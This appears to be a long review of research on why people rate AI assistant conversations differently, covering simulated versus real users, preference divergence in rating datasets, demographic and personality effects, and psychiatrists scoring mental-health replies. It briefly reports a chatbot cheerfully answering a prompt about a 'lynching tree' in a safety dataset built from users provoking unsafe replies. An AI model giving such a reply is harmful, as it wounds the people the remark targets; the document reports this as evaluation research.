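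The researchers acknowledge that the check doesn't show that real people with those traits would behave the same way. It compares a simulated user with its instructions, so a caricature could pass. Language models did the checking, and the main one, GPT-6 Luna, also played most of the users.

In health, the researchers instead checked whether each trait appeared when the conversation gave it a chance to. The trusting, informed user showed its traits in 81% of such cases, the private novice in 34%, and a similar but distrustful novice in only 18%. The two novices' task scores differed by just 0.2 points, which could mean that distrust has little effect on a consultation or, given the 18% figure, that the simulated patient hardly showed any distrust.

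Research on simulators supports both halves of the objection. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict when real users would abandon a conversation. GPT-5.4 picked the right turn in 3.9% of 735 dialogues and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%. The researchers also altered the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to make it behave more like a user. Its writing became more realistic, but it exaggerated the behaviour it had been told to show by an average of 17.9 percentage points relative to real users. This figure shows that exaggeration is a real risk, but it can't be used to correct the results of Deng and colleagues, who used written cards instead of this technique.

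Comparisons with people suggest that ordinary simulated users are too easy to serve. In the customer service study by Zhou and colleagues, 29.0% of people's messages were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of messages from GPT-4o playing the customer. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Describing users in more detail does not necessarily make a simulator more realistic. When the researchers added the observed human habits to the instructions for another simulator, GPT-5 mini, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

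The gaps in PersonaChatBench may therefore be larger or smaller than they would be with real people. The experiment still shows that an assistant's performance can depend heavily on what the user writes later in the conversation, even when the conversations start identically.

### Real people with the same medical scenario

Bean and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind with real people. In 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Participants received up to two of ten medical scenarios, also at random, and had to name the relevant conditions and choose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant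 conditions. Each group supplied 600 responses, so about 60 people discussed each scenario with each assistant.

The researchers also gave each assistant the full text of the scenarios without a person in between. The table shows how often each assistant mentioned at least one relevant condition.

| Assistant | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
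| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

If the scenarios were equally hard, two independent attempts by GPT-4o with the full text would differ about 10% of the time in whether a relevant condition came up. Two people using GPT-4o would differ about 45% of the time. Both figures are upper limits, because differences in difficulty would lower them. The low limit for the full text suggests that the assistant's random variation alone could not make many pairs differ, but the people's messages could.

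Participants did even worse in their final answers, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was better at naming conditions and about as good at choosing an action. Much of this further drop came after the assistant had replied. It suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34.0% of them correct, and people often failed to pick out the right ones. Differences in the final answers therefore reflect both the advice people got and how they used it. The same is true of the 35.3% of SimulatorArena's maths pairs in which only one user reached the right answer.

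The study also tested simulated patients, with GPT-4o playing each patient ten times for every scenario and assistant. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right action in all ten conversations or in none. Real people varied much more, and the simulated patients' success at naming conditions on a given scenario was unrelated to real people's success. The simulated patients had no individual cards, so they are a weaker test than the users in PersonaChatBench. Still, the results show that repeating a conversation with one generic simulated user can miss most of the variation among people.

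Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a shopping assistant with real users. It succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. An automatic check decided whether each task had succeeded, so the gap can't come from one group rating more strictly. The result doesn't prove that dialect caused the gap, because the groups may have differed in other ways that affected their messages.

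All the assistants in the medical and shopping studies date from 2024, and newer ones may lose less information in conversation. But the health results in PersonaChatBench suggest that the problem persists, because even 2026 assistants learned less from users who volunteered less.

### Why this variance isn't rater error

When two users' scores differ because one received worse help, the difference reflects the assistant's performance. Averaging it away as rater error would hide how unevenly the assistant serves people. Having everyone score one standard transcript might raise agreement between raters, but it would also hide this unevenness by leaving out conversations with users for whom the assistant works badly.

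Assistants differ in how much they depend on the user's cooperation, so a poor result can't be blamed entirely on a user who withheld a symptom or left early. In the health tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.1 and MiniMax M3 scored 62.7 with the informed user, but with the private novice Astra scored 54.9 and MiniMax M3 scored 60.6. A company that tested the two only with informed, forthcoming people would see almost no difference between them and would miss MiniMax M3's lead of nearly six points with people who say little. The company might still prefer Astra, which was far better at meeting the requests that users did make.

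Random variation in the replies is also a property of the assistant. If it tells one person with a dangerous headache to go to hospital and another to lie down, its average quality does not help the second person.

Differences in raters' strictness and taste may still explain part of the score gap in a matched pair. Researchers can isolate differences in the help each user received by applying the same criteria to both conversations, as Deng and colleagues did, or by having the same outside raters read both.

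## Different preferences about the same reply

Two people who read the same reply often disagree about whether it is good. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why, using two large datasets of human ratings, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In both, outside raters judged two replies to the same prompt, and most of the prompts came from real users.

### How often readers prefer opposite replies

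MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of replies. Four people judged each pair, choosing the better reply or declaring a tie, and said whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters each. These raters scored each reply's helpfulness separately from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from the difference between the two scores, treating one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

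A pair counted as diverging if its raters disagreed about which reply was better, unless every rater had declared a tie or only a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, raters had significant preferences in opposite directions. HelpSteer2 raters disagreed less often, but a larger share of their disagreements were strong.

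Weighted kappa with squared distances was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the squared differences between raters were 73% and 61% as large as chance would produce. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back. Developers who use the public version therefore see more agreement between raters than there was.

The raters all read the same text, and strictness doesn't change which of two replies a rater prefers. These opposite choices therefore come from differences in what the raters prefer, momentary inconsistency, or both.

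### What readers disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one assistant described itself and the other showed a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
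| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 words on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two styles of hot pot, as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | An explanation of Schrödinger's cat with or without the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics | 10% | 10% |
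| Refusal, safety | Asked about physically disciplining a pet, one assistant objected and the other listed methods | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal, capabilities | One assistant said it couldn't evaluate a garbled sum and the other tried | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One assistant helped design a game about overthrowing the US government and the other declined | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise that Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
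| Errors in a reply | One assistant offered a method for finding prime numbers as the answer to a different mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |

One pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. For example, the longer necklace reply was also a numbered list, so a reader who disliked it may have objected to the length, the list or both.

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures the traits that human feedback rewards, found that MultiPref raters favoured more verbose and more structured replies on average. The two findings are compatible. If two-thirds of readers prefer the longer reply, it will win most votes, but four readers chosen at random will still disagree about 79% of the time.

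In MultiPref, raters disagreed more often about how an assistant should refuse than about whether it should. Refusals are nearly absent from the HelpSteer2 column, probably because the prompts differ, as MultiPref includes some from a collection of harmful requests.

The errors in the last row are mistakes in the replies, such as false statements, not mistakes by the raters. They can lead to either kind of disagreement. One rater may miss a false statement that another notices, which is a rating mistake, or both may notice it and disagree about how much it matters, which is closer to a difference in preference.

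### One request, two purposes

A request is underspecified if it leaves out something the assistant needs to know to answer well. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking how antibiotics work against bacteria, where a good answer depends on what the person already knows. One reply might explain in three plain sentences that antibiotics damage bacteria or stop them multiplying, and do nothing against viruses. Another might list the main classes of antibiotics and the part of the bacterial cell each one attacks.

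| Reader | Plain reply | Technical reply | Reader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent of a child with a new prescription | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Pharmacy student before an exam | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Reply's average | 6.5 | 6.5 | |

The parent can't follow the technical reply, and the plain one teaches the student nothing that will be on the exam, so each score is right for the reader who gave it. Neither reader is stricter, and neither reply is better on average, so all the variation in the table is rater-specific preference. Each reply fails one of the two readers, but a developer who saw only the averages would conclude that it doesn't matter which one the assistant gives.

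Unlike a disagreement about taste, this one should disappear once both readers know who is asking. If the student learned that a worried parent had sent the question, she would probably prefer the plain reply too. Outside raters usually have to guess who is asking.

Malaviya and colleagues tested whether supplying missing details helps. They first used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 prompts from five common test sets, and it labeled 18% as lacking essential information and 76% as open-ended. Language models then supplied missing details, such as the user's expertise or budget, and people compared pairs of replies with or without those details. The test covered three pairs of assistants, with 100 prompts each and three readers per prompt.

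The details raised agreement by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points when the replies were unchanged, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Part of the gain may also come from readers taking extra care, because those who received the details had to check both replies against them before choosing. The only significant gain was 8.7 points for one pair of assistants, when the assistants also received the details and wrote different replies.

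Even with the details, agreement on the unchanged replies was only 71% to 75%, measured as the average share of readers who sided with the majority. Three people choosing at random, each declaring a tie one time in ten, would reach about 69% on this measure. Unclear purposes may account for some of the disagreement, but readers who knew the purpose still disagreed a great deal.

### Preference or mistake?

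*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal if it comes from raters' beliefs and experiences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement in their two datasets comes from individual preference rather than rater error. They found that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified requests influenced over 75% of the disagreements. If they are right, reward models and automated judges fail to reflect real differences between people when they pick a clear winner in pairs of replies that raters disagree on.

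Their explanation is plausible, and a later analysis makes it unlikely that unqualified raters caused most of the disagreement. Two of the four raters on each MultiPref pair were screened experts, and the other two were crowdworkers. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs. A single careless rater can't produce such a split, but mistakes by both raters in a group can.

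However, we can't conclude from the 75% figure that preference was the cause. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes by reading the prompts and replies, and none of their ten categories covers careless or confused raters. If someone had chosen between the necklace replies at random, the researchers would probably still have put the pair under verbosity, because one reply was nearly seven times as long as the other. They also labelled only diverging pairs, so we don't know whether differences in length are more common among these than among pairs on which everyone agreed.

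The labels are also uncertain. The three researchers agreed moderately well on the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. The frequencies come from at most 150 pairs per dataset, too few to tell whether verbosity is a more common cause in HelpSteer2 (44%) than in MultiPref (38%).

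Even a modest rate of mistakes could produce this much divergence. Suppose everyone prefers the same reply in each pair, but each rater picks the wrong one 12% of the time. The probability that four raters don't all choose the same reply is

1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴ = 0.40

This roughly matches the share of diverging pairs in MultiPref, even though the calculation assumes no difference in taste. The calculation ignores ties, and the 12% error rate is an assumption, but not an extreme one. Raters with that error rate would choose the same reply on two occasions 79% of the time, whereas ten people who repeated their judgements after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did so only 68% of the time.

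Raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 did not judge the same pair twice, so the data can't distinguish preference from momentary inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues may well be right that many of the disagreements reflect preference, but they haven't established that most do.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) used a design that could help separate real disagreement from mistakes, though on a different task. Four annotators judged how pairs of sentences relate in meaning and explained their answers. In a second round, they read all 1,933 answers with explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them, and judged whether each explanation made sense. If an annotator rejects their own earlier explanation, the answer was probably a mistake. If two opposite answers both pass this check, the disagreement is more likely to be real. A study of chat replies could do the same by asking the person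 who preferred the 53-word necklace reply for a reason, then later showing that reason to all the raters.

Even if each rater scored consistently, raters could still interpret "helpful" differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that it may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. This matters for HelpSteer2, whose raters scored overall helpfulness.

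### Tastes that persist from reply to reply

Following the same person across many replies gives better evidence of rater-specific preference, because random mistakes don't consistently favour one style. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, using the Community Alignment dataset. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, 3,603 people in five countries took part, with a median of 26 conversations each. They were asked to follow their own opinion instead of an external rubric, so a minority view was not a wrong answer.

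Movva and colleagues used a program to find features that often distinguish one reply from another, such as paragraphs instead of bullet points. For each feature they fitted a model of this form:

probability of choosing reply A = σ(a + b × feature difference + c × length difference)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The coefficient b measures how much a particular rater likes the feature, and it would be the same for all raters if they had the same taste. The length term separates a liking for lists from a liking for long replies.

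The preference for paragraphs or lists varied most across raters, with a standard deviation of 0.42. The next most divisive feature, whether the assistant drafted a requested text in prose or as an outline or template, had a standard deviation of 0.22. Raters on average strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This estimate may be somewhat high, because careless raters, whose choices have little to do with format, also increase the spread of b, and because the model assumes that tastes follow a bell curve.

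Some raters also explained their choices in writing. A language model compared the explanations for 5,000 choices with the features the program had found in the replies. The explanation matched at least one of these features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features that were absent from the replies. The raters' stated reasons therefore had some connection with real differences between the replies, although people can't always say accurately why they chose something.

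A persistent preference may still explain only a small part of a rater's choices. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 conversations to learn whether a rater preferred paragraphs or lists. This improved their predictions of that rater's other choices by at most 1.1% on a standard accuracy measure (AUC). They adjusted only for this preference, so a fuller description of the rater might help more.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) report much larger differences between people. They ranked assistants separately for 115 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and compare two assistants' replies. The correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings, but only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry ratings. They take this as strong evidence that overall rankings don't fit most individuals.

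Much of that gap could be chance. The dataset covers 20 assistants, and some users had cast only 25 votes, enough to see each assistant two or three times. Users also asked different questions, so someone who mostly wanted code could rank the assistants differently from someone who wanted stories, even if both would have agreed on every reply. Both methods used the same votes, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.04 suggests that the individual rankings were too unstable to measure anyone's taste well.

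## How much age, background and personality explain

Some tastes, such as preferring paragraphs to lists, persist from one reply to the next and may be more common in some groups than in others. If people under 35 mostly want one kind of assistant and people over 55 another, a developer could predict much of the disagreement from age. Several studies have found that groups differ on average, but people within the same group still disagree a great deal.

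### Rankings by age, ethnicity and politics

The largest study of group differences is HUMAINE, in which Petrova and colleagues had each participant send the same messages to two unnamed assistants. It covered 28 assistants and 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers recruited participants from 22 demographic strata: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK.

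Every participant belongs to several of these groups at once. If a young Asian Democrat prefers assistant A, the reason could be age, ethnicity, politics or none of them. The researchers therefore fitted one hierarchical model to all the comparisons. It gives each assistant a general strength, plus an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. For a given participant,

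advantage of A over B = (strength of A − strength of B) + (adjustments for A − adjustments for B) / √3

For each assistant, the model adds the three adjustments that apply to the participant and divides the sum by √3, which keeps their combined effect on the same scale as a single adjustment. The larger A's advantage, the more likely A is to win. A separate term allows for ties.

If young people of every ethnicity and party favour an assistant, the model estimates this preference as an effect of age. It also shrinks estimated effects towards zero when there is little evidence for them, so a few unusual participants can't create a large group effect. The researchers weighted the results to match the census.

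Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 assistants. An assistant's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank improved with raters' age, and it came first among older people in both countries.

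### What the shifts in rank mean

A shift of 2.8 places is modest in a list of 28 assistants. Two unrelated rankings of that length would differ by about 9.3 places on average, so the age groups largely agreed on which assistants were good and which were poor.

Small changes in score can also shift ranks when assistants are nearly tied. Suppose ten assistants win between 48% and 52% of their comparisons, in equal steps. An assistant that wins one more comparison in every 50 gains two percentage points and climbs about four places. HUMAINE had many near ties. Below the top two, Magistral Medium's uncertainty interval overlapped with those of its closest rivals, and many lower-ranked assistants were statistically indistinguishable.

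Chance alone could cause shifts of this size in a single group. The study's 119,890 judgements cover five questions, so there were about 24,000 comparisons. If these were spread evenly, each assistant would have been in about 285 comparisons within one age group in one country, and its win rate there would have a standard error of about three percentage points. The hierarchical model reduces this noise by using all the data together, but can't remove it.

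Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole age effect. Magistral Medium did worse with older raters in both countries, and age groups are larger than most of the ethnic and political ones, so their raw results should be less noisy. But the statistical model pulls small groups more strongly towards the average, which may make the shifts by ethnicity and politics look smaller than they are.

It is also unclear whether the age groups differed in their tastes or in what they asked about. Participants chose their own topics, so an assistant might rank higher among young people because it handled their topics better. The statistical model also assumes that age has the same effect whatever a person's politics or ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on how often groups declared a tie. It held fairly well for age and politics in the US, but less well for politics and ethnicity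 in the UK, where one combination had only 26 observations.

A difference between group averages can explain very little of the variation between individuals, even when the groups rank the assistants differently. Suppose 60% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer assistant A to assistant B, the two groups are the same size, and nobody declares a tie. A then wins among younger people and B among older people. But the variance of individual choices is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variance between the group averages is 0.1² = 0.01, so age explains 4% of the variance.

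| Two people chosen at random | Chance that they disagree |
|---|---|
| Both young, or both old | 48% |
| One young, one old | 52% |
| Any two people | 50% |

Petrova and colleagues show that average preferences shift with age, but they do not estimate the share of individual variance that age explains. Their model has no term for the individual participant, so it can't separate a person's lasting taste from momentary inconsistency.

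All three authors work for Prolific, which recruits research participants and so benefits from their conclusion that leaderboards need demographically representative samples. This is no reason to dismiss the results, and they have released the data for others to check. But the rank shifts alone are weak support for the claim that a single leaderboard hides important differences between groups.

### Ratings linked to individual profiles

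An earlier study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), collected much more information about each person. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, gave their age, gender, ethnicity, religion and education, and described in their own words how an AI system should behave. They then held up to about six conversations on topics of their choice. In each one, they scored up to four assistants' replies to their opening message on a scale from 1 to 100, with the numbers hidden.

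Rankings again varied with the sample. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. But rankings also changed a good deal between random samples of 100 people, so some of these regional shifts may be noise.

How well a model did also depended on the topic. Zephyr 7B did well when people raised controversial subjects but not when they could talk about anything, while the opposite was true of Claude 2. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones did, which supports the suspicion that age differences in HUMAINE arose partly because the age groups asked different questions. But different questions can't fully explain disagreement. Kirk and colleagues found that people preferred different replies even when their opening messages were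 nearly identical, such as when they asked whether God exists.

No assistant was the first choice of a majority of participants. Even the most popular one among Americans had a 45% chance of being chosen first when it appeared alongside three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, so people shared some preferences.

### Personalised assistants tested on the same people

If individual tastes are strong and stable, an assistant trained on one person's past ratings should please that person more than one trained on everyone's. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 of the original participants, who returned about two years later. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a generic version of Llama 3.1 8B. Another was the same model further trained on all PRISM participants' preferences, and a third also learned a separate representation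 of each participant from that person's own ratings.

The fourth model's instructions contained either the participant's demographic details or a longer profile that also drew on their past conversations and ratings. It received no further training. Some participants got an 8B version and others a 70B version.

| Model | Chosen after the opening reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model |
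|---|---|---|
| Trained on the individual's ratings as well | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a profile of the participant | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Training on everyone's preferences brought most of the improvement in ratings, and adapting to the individual added only 1.46 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People's rankings after the conversation showed no significant difference between the two trained models.

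Putting a profile in the instructions made the assistant less popular than giving it no information. The version given only demographic details averaged 52 points, the one given a longer profile 59, and the individually trained model 65. These results don't prove that personal information is useless, because the profiled models wrote shorter replies and participants generally preferred longer ones. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the profiled models no longer did significantly worse in participants' choices and rankings.

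The gain from individual training may be small because most people like much the same things, or because the method learned little about each person from an average of about 46 scored replies in PRISM. Outdated preferences are a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that their statement from 2023 still described what they wanted. But people were not very consistent even within one session. When they rated and ranked the same four conversations, they picked the same favourite both ways only 68.8% of the time, which limits how well any personalised model can appear to do.

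The researchers also tested whether a profile is enough to predict a person's choice. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values and stated preferences, showed it the participant's four conversations, and asked it to rank the models as that person would. GPT-4o named the person's favourite in 40.1% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. When it held its own conversations in the person's place, it named the favourite correctly in 32.3% of cases. Always naming the individually trained model would have matched 31.8% of participants' choices after the opening reply, so the profile may have added very little in the second test.

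### Safety judgements

Groups might differ more about safety than about helpfulness, because a remark that seems harmless to one person may remind another of violence or discrimination. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested this in *DICES Dataset* by having 123 people in the US each rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Differences between groups therefore couldn't come from their having read different conversations. The researchers then removed 19 people for poor-quality work, such as giving every conversation the same answer, which left 104.

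Each person answered 16 detailed safety questions, and a single "yes" made the overall judgement unsafe. The raters' majority judgement differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these the expert considered the reply unsafe.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example in which ratings differed by race. A user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% judged this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the gap.

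Even in this conversation, race explains only about 11% of the variance in whether the 48 raters judged the reply unsafe, as 16 Black and nine White raters did. Two Black raters chosen at random would disagree 44% of the time and two White raters 48%, compared with 55% for one Black and one White rater. The researchers chose this conversation to illustrate a group difference, so race probably explains less of the variance in a typical conversation.

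Homan and colleagues also analysed a larger set of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the US and India. Younger raters were more likely to judge a conversation unsafe. The effect of gender varied by ethnic group. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous raters seemed particularly sensitive to the most harmful conversations, but the study included only ten Indigenous raters.

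### Personality and experience

Demographic categories may be too broad to capture what makes people rate differently, so some researchers have measured personality instead. In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues (2022) had an experimental conversational agent tell users a story about a party. During the story, the agent asked questions such as whether they liked talking to many people at parties or would check on someone who looked sad. The researchers used the answers to measure extraversion and agreeableness (a tendency to be kind and cooperative).

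Among 195 users, more agreeable people gave their conversations higher ratings. Extraverted people also tended to rate higher, but this result was not statistically significant. The two traits together explained 4.5% of the variance in ratings, and the rest includes differences between the conversations. Personality might explain more if it were measured better, because the study used only two questions to measure agreeableness, and people's answers to them were not very consistent.

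Later work on personality reports larger effects, but from very small samples. In *Personality Matters* (2025), Yunusov, Chen and colleagues sorted 32 students into four personality types and had each student do four tasks with either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. "Idealists" (imaginative and driven by values, according to the personality test) gave an average of 4.4 out of 5 to Claude and 3.6 to GPT-4. Analytical "Rationals" gave 3.7 to Claude and 4.3 to GPT-4. Across all students, the two assistants scored almost the same, at 3.85 and 3.87.

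Only four students of each type used each assistant, and nobody rated both, so one strict student among the four could have lowered an assistant's average considerably. The gaps were 1.44 standard deviations for Idealists and 1.31 for Rationals. With four people on each side and each student counted once, a gap would have to reach about 1.73 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If these differences held up, they would be an example of opposite preferences that the overall average doesn't show.

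In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 an outgoing, methodical or neutral style and tested it with 26 people. The fit between a user's personality and the assistant's style explained more variance than broad personality traits did. The style people trusted most varied between planning a trip, choosing a phone and checking a health claim. These results are only suggestive, because there were about nine people for each combination of style and task.

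Relevant experience may also predict ratings better than age or gender does. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people rated answers from language models and human therapists. Those with less than a year's experience of therapy rated the models' answers lower, while age, gender and education did not significantly predict the scores.

### How much disagreement remains within groups

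The safety ratings give the best estimate of how much variation remains after accounting for demographics, because many people rated each conversation. Homan and colleagues first fitted a model with two sources of variation besides random error: how unsafe a conversation generally seemed, and how strict a rater was, meaning how readily they called conversations unsafe. Converting their published figures back to variances gives about 32% for conversations and 28% for strictness. The remaining 40% combines rater-specific preference and momentary inconsistency.

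They then added race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection. The remaining variance between raters rose from 0.71 to 0.81 on the model's scale, when it should have fallen sharply if these factors explained why some raters were stricter than others. In a version that also allowed the effects of race to depend on the other characteristics, it was 0.65, about 8% below the original figure. Raters with the same demographic characteristics therefore differed in strictness about as much as raters in general.

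This comparison is inexact. Forty-four raters did not report their race or ethnicity, so the models may not cover exactly the same people. The method also mainly tests whether groups differ in overall strictness. If Black and White raters react differently to a few conversations, such as the one about the lynching tree, most of that difference stays in the remaining 40%.

By another measure, demographics and the phase of data collection together explained about 28% of the variance. This figure is best read as an upper limit for demographics, because the phase had the largest effects and the last phase contained more harmful conversations.

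Work on other kinds of text also suggests that group membership is a poor guide to individual ratings. According to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), a 2023 analysis of eight datasets found that age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variance between raters. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) describes a language model trained to predict individuals' ratings on several tasks, including one on safety. Adding demographic details barely improved its predictions for people whose ratings it had not been trained on.

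The effect depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, describes clearer group differences on socially charged questions than on tasks such as judging whether two words are similar. A company testing how an assistant talks about race therefore has more reason to compare groups than one testing how well it summarises emails. Either company needs several raters from each group, because one person's score can't represent everyone of the same age or ethnicity.

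## Strict raters, lenient raters and competing professional standards

People of the same age or ethnicity can differ greatly in strictness. Even experts with the same professional training disagree, and the reason is often hard to see in their scores. A low score can come from a rater who scores every reply harshly, or from one who thinks a good reply must contain something that other raters don't require.

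Suppose three raters score two replies to someone who describes symptoms of depression. Both replies recommend seeing a doctor, but only the second says the user is talking to an AI.

| Rater | Recommends a doctor | Recommends a doctor and states that it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4 | 5 |
| Strict, with the same standard | 2 | 3 |
| Requires the statement | 2 | 5 |

The strict rater scores both replies two points below the lenient one. The rater who requires the statement agrees with the lenient rater on the second reply but not the first. If no reply in a study contained the statement, the strict rater and the rater who requires it would give identical scores, and no statistical method could tell them apart. Something close to this happened when Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to score replies to mental health messages.

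### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user with a drinking problem mentions only an "elaborate" after-work routine, while another admits to drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

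The psychiatrists had 4 to 13 years of clinical experience. In a 90-minute calibration session they went through the rubric, practised on other replies and discussed their differences. Each then scored all 360 replies on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) without knowing which model had written them. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
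|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
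| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Single-rater reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and was 0.269 when the researchers pooled all factors. One psychiatrist's score is therefore a poor predictor of another's. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability to between 0.223 and 0.556. Reaching even 0.6 on boundaries would take about 16 psychiatrists.

Low reliability on the two harm factors may be less worrying. Mean scores on those factors were mostly around 4 or higher, so the replies may have differed too little for anyone to rank them reliably.

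The psychiatrists disagreed more about some risks than others. Their scores differed from the three-rater mean by an average of 0.598 points on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 points for self-harm and 0.461 points for ADHD. The 0.14-point difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256) but small on a 5-point scale. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. However, the pattern is not specific to suicide, since replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations produced slightly more disagreement, at 0.602 points.

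### Why rater C gave almost every reply a 2

The boundaries factor measured how clearly a reply explained the assistant's limits and advised professional help where needed. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a score of 2, while Rater A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. Rater C gave a score of 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Rater A scored 4.

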